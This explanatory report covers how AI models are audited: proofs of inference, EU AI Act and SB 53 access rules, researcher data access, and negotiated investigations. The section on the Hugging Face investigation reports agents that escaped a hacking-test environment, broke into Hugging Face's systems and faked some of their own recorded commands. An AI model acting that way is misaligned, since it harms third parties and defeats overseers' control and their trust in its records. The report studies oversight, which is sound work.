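Suppose the bank's model correctly drafts "Your overdraft fee is 20 dollars", and a faulty output filter replaces this with the standard text about 35 dollars. The proof of the draft is still valid, because it covers only the step from the enlarged prompt h(x) to the draft y′, not the steps from the student's question x to h(x) or from y′ to the text the student read, g(y′). If the retrieval service had supplied an outdated page with the wrong fee, the model could have copied that fee into its draft, and the proof would again be valid. Song explicitly states that the proofs do not guarantee the truth of information from outside tools or the work of separate classifiers.

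The bank could also put its own programs into enclaves. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* does this for each service in its system. An auditor could then establish exactly which filter ran, but would still have to test how well it worked.

A proven score has the same weakness. In Schnabl and colleagues' experiment, the 51.4% score on MMLU counted replies as wrong if the grading program couldn't read them. Leaving those replies out raises the score to 57.4%. An enclave would attest either figure, depending on the grading code it received. It would also attest a score on a banking benchmark that hardly mentions overdrafts, or on one whose questions the model had memorised. If the AI company could run the audit five times and publish only the best result, the published score would mislead even though each attestation was genuine. To prevent this, the public log would have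 to include every run.

A proof also can't show that a model behaves the same way whether or not its input looks like a test. The same weights compute the reply in both cases, so both proofs are valid.

### What customers can get today

The large API providers don't yet offer any of this with their models, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI in use. Google and Amazon rent out machines with TEEs, but neither offers attested inference through its model API (Vertex AI for Google, Bedrock for Amazon). The survey found no documentation of confidential inference from Anthropic or OpenAI. It describes the hardware as ready and suggests that providers could comply if a regulator required attestation within two to three years.

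Smaller companies have started to sell proofs. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the start-up Attestable announced zero-knowledge proofs of inference in August 2026, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and early results from a single H100. Anthropic has published an open-source prototype called FlashProve, but the published results are for Meta's model, not Claude.

The bank could already get an attestation by renting a protected machine and running an open model on it. The bank would then be the host, so its customers would have to check its attestation instead of the AI company's. If it prefers a closed model, it can at least ask its supplier for a digest of the weights now, so that any later proof can refer to it.

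## What must providers document or open, and what access do auditors get?

If the AI company refuses to give the bank a digest of the model's weights, the bank can do little. European and Californian law give the fullest access to public authorities. Firms that build on a model get some documentation, and the public gets less. An independent auditor relies mostly on the access companies choose to grant.

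### Who reads the EU's documentation

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, requires their providers to write three documents for different readers.

- **Technical documentation** covers how the provider trained and tested the model, and the results of its evaluation. National authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's department for enforcing the Act, can request it.
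- **Information for firms that build on the model** has to give them a good understanding of what it can and can't do, subject to protection for trade secrets.
- **A summary of the training content** is open to everyone.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 53*. The bank can ask for the second document. A journalist or an academic can read only the third, which is of little help in checking whether the model quotes the right overdraft fee. The details missing from a claim such as "scores 92% on benchmark B" may well be in the technical documentation, but authorities must keep it confidential. A company can therefore comply with Article 53 without publishing a model card.

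Providers can show that they comply by following a Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. It includes a standard documentation form that marks each item as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for firms building on the model. The bank can use the form as a list of what to request. The code is voluntary. When it came out, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that don't follow it have to show the Commission in some other way that they comply.

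Providers of open models don't have to write the first two documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free licence. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. An auditor can run a smaller open model at will but may find no account of how its developer tested it.

### When the Commission can demand access

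The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the documents it has requested are not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can then request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a provider that refuses access faces a fine. The power applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*.

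The wording is broad enough to cover weights and activations, though it mentions neither. But each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the AI Office may first talk to the provider about its internal tests. The provider will therefore know an evaluation is coming, so the Commission's experts should also send some of their prompts through ordinary accounts.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that amended the Act, added powers over finished systems. Under the text in EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose provider also developed the model, such as the ChatGPT app. The Office can order the provider to give access to a system and explain it. It can also inspect the provider's offices, question its staff and appoint outside auditors. Companies that refuse can face penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they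 do not comply.

The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. Such an order might preserve a withdrawn checkpoint or the logs of a disputed reply, if the company receives it before deleting them.

The bank's chatbot falls outside these powers because the bank didn't develop the model. A national authority supervises the chatbot, while the AI Office supervises the model behind it. If the chatbot quotes a student the wrong fee, the two authorities may have to combine their evidence to find out whether the model or the bank's own services caused the error.

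### Logs and the new dates

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the firms that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the bank would have to keep logs for a chatbot that assesses loan applicants. It probably wouldn't have to for the chatbot in the student's case, which quotes overdraft fees.

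The logging duty is also loosely worded, because the Act lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. A lender could arguably comply without storing the enlarged prompt or the model's draft, the two entries an auditor would most want. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If a bank disputes a March audit in late September, it may already have deleted the March logs.

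These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for uses on the Act's main list, which includes credit assessment. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms this date in its notice *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI in products that certain EU safety laws already regulate, the date is August 2, 2028. The Omnibus attributes the delay to late technical standards and preparations in member states, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. A private lender that launches its system in November 2027 does not have to comply until it significantly changes the system's design.

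The Omnibus gives firms in the bank's position some help with their suppliers. A firm that builds a high-risk system on another company's model needs a written agreement covering information and technical access, and either side can now be fined for breaking that rule. Under a separate provision, when a firm turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose known failure modes and give access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly ruled out such a use beforehand, which many suppliers will presumably do in their terms.

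### California's SB 53

SB 53, a Californian law in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with exceptional amounts of computing power to publish a transparency report with each new such model, including its intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of outside evaluators. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents. In this respect SB 53 is more useful to an independent auditor than Article 53 of the AI Act, because it requires something close to a public model card.

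Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The office receives reports of "critical safety incidents" too, but few incidents qualify. Goyal and colleagues describe the definition as centred on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks when hundreds of the agents got out of the testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this serious breach, because it grew out of an evaluation and caused no reported injuries. An empty incident record is therefore weak evidence that nothing serious has happened.

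| Document or record | Who may read it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation for models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | August 2025 |
| EU information for firms that build on a model | Those firms | August 2025 |
| EU summary of training content | Anyone | August 2025 |
| Logs of high-risk systems in the EU | The firms that keep them, and authorities on request | December 2027 or August 2028 |
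| SB 53 frameworks and transparency reports | Anyone, with redactions | January 2026 |
| SB 53 incident reports and internal-use summaries | California's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |

Neither law gives an independent researcher a right to query a model or to read its logs.

### How mandated access has worked for social media

Researchers do have such a right with very large online platforms. Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms to give researchers access to publicly accessible data for studying risks, such as those to elections. Most platforms do this through a research API. In *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) checked whether researchers can retrieve what users see.

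Researchers ran one artificial account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and another on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They saved everything each platform sent to the browser, which included over 4,000 posts. Between March and June 2025, they looked for the same posts through the platforms' research APIs. About 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts were available. For those posts, the APIs provided 17% of TikTok's data fields and 42% of Instagram's.

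The reasons for the missing posts differ. On Instagram, Meta at first gave full access only to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers. That rule would exclude 49% of the posts the account saw, almost exactly the reported loss. Meta has since lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers and then to 100, which would exclude 11% and 2.5%. The share of Instagram posts missing is therefore probably much lower now than the reported figure.

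Most of the missing TikTok posts were probably no longer on the platform. By March 4, 2025, 23% of the saved posts were offline, which accounts for nearly all of the 25% that researchers couldn't retrieve. Only 54% of political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the rest, so a study of election content based on the API would miss nearly half of the posts shown to the account.

The percentages for data fields are rougher. The Instagram figure comes from a single post with 236 fields, and the TikTok figure from an earlier comparison in 2023. Counting fields also gives an internal serial number the same weight as a fact-checking label. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record warnings or limits on a post's reach, which an auditor of the platform would look for first.

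Other rules make the data hard to use as evidence. TikTok requires researchers to refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete whatever the API no longer returns. Meta sends researchers lists of posts to delete and makes them certify that they have done so. An auditor who follows these rules can't keep the raw record needed in a later dispute. Non-academic researchers must also work inside TikTok's own computing environment. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the company can monitor everything they do there and that its staff check larger queries before releasing results. A platform that can see researchers' searches can also learn which posts to remove, as Meta did with the regulators' keywords in Japan.

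Bekavac and Mayer followed only two accounts, both interested in politics, so the percentages may not hold for other users. They could find the gaps only because they had a second source of data, and collecting that data may have conflicted with the platforms' terms. The Commission has begun to enforce the law. It fined X €120 million, partly for giving researchers too little access, and reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta.

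Much of the trouble comes from the law not defining "publicly accessible data", which left the platforms to decide what counts. Article 92 of the AI Act likewise doesn't define "appropriate technical means". The Commission can still be more precise in the detailed rules it must adopt for these evaluations.

### What companies grant voluntarily

Where these laws don't apply, auditors have to negotiate for access. Auditors inside a company get more, but Ojewale and colleagues warn that internal audits can amount to "audit washing", which gives false assurance. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Developers that give more access do so under contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and they can influence the assessment's timing, its scope and what the assessors publish.

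They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and examines particular systems | The best of current practice; recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
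| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, nobody can yet perform an audit that would rule out the kinds of manipulation described earlier. Several people behind the proposal work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more auditing. But they also want a body modelled on the PCAOB to audit the auditors, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

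### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July breach is an example of negotiated access in a serious case. Goyal and colleagues cite it as a warning and describe the terms of access accurately. But some of those terms look less restrictive in the investigators' own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

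| Term, according to Goyal and colleagues | Further detail from METR |
|---|---|
| Three researchers | Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group |
| Six days at OpenAI's offices | OpenAI planned two days, then invited them back twice with more data |
| Seven agreed questions | Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post; OpenAI asked for the seventh |
| No queries to the main model | OpenAI said its own researchers had no access either, since it had deactivated and encrypted the model |
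| OpenAI could redact non-public information | METR could describe the scope and terms, and found no important redactions beyond those it noted |

Goyal and colleagues also call this the only external investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, but as an adviser.

The investigators took no payment but accepted API credits worth about $400,000. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain-of-thought. They couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure, so they depended on the company to select the data. They checked that selection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent who wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95%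 of the activity on the main message board. Any auditor who receives logs from the company under investigation could run the same kind of check.

Other weaknesses were harder to remove. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked some of their own recorded commands, mostly as small experiments. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents in the incident had also run on. METR says the analysis agents were often unreliable and their work was difficult to check.

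The agreed questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went and whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. METR also acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

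The main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. Outsiders had no endpoint to test it through, so even a perfect audit of OpenAI's public API would have missed it. This is why Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models that companies use only internally.

### Why companies limit access

Companies resist giving access mainly to protect trade secrets and private data. They also worry that a competitor could copy their model by training its own on the model's replies. Goyal and colleagues cite research showing that even an API can reveal a model's characteristics and pieces of its training data, and can help people find ways around its safeguards.

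The risk of copying is a weak argument against an ordinary black-box audit, since any customer can already buy the 3,000 replies an auditor might need. It is a much stronger argument against giving auditors access to chain-of-thought or to weights, which a thief could run indefinitely. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI let METR publicly quote only thirty passages of raw reasoning, although the investigators' private report had included more than a hundred.

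Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and the public could get a redacted report. This reduces most of the risk of leaks but doesn't make the auditor any more independent, because the company still controls the building, the data and often the auditor's next contract.

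Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that won't open its model's internals could bargain by offering auditors more queries or computing power instead. Their experiments suggest that this would work for measuring differences between groups but not for spotting falsified answers.

Brundage and colleagues, like Metaxa and Engler, recommend legal safe harbours for researchers who test models without an invitation, provided the researchers act in good faith and follow established practice. A safe harbour protects the access researchers already have, which for most is an ordinary account.

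### When more evidence makes a report worse

Even if an AI company opens its model's internals, the auditor still has to use that evidence properly. If AI does the reading, as it largely did for METR, it may not use the evidence properly. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small Qwen model write audit reports on 60 passages from laws and policies about AI. Each report had to identify the issues in a passage and cite evidence. Yoo varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports, and human reviewers scored 240 of them from 1 to 5.

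Some reports could draw only on surface evidence, such as key sentences from the passage. Others used white-box evidence, readings from the internal workings of another small model, Gemma, as it processed the passage. In a control, Yoo secretly swapped in the white-box evidence from a different passage.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
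|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| White-box only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| White-box from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

Reports written with white-box evidence contained about ten citations each instead of four, but the passage gave less support to their claims. The Qwen model cited the wrong passage's evidence almost as often as the right one's. In 39 of those 60 reports, the conclusions were largely correct but the evidence cited for them was irrelevant, and only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would have accepted these reports.

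The task was unfavourable to white-box evidence because the answer to each question was in the passage, and Gemma's internal state is a poor guide to what a law requires. The result doesn't count against using activations to detect lies, where Goyal and colleagues found a benefit. Both models were also small, and Yoo didn't test whether human auditors make the same mistake.

An auditor can still use the same control. Before relying on an AI system to interpret the bank's traces or a model's activations, the auditor can give the system the records of a different complaint. If the system explains the student's wrong fee just as confidently from those records, its explanation from the right ones is very weak evidence.
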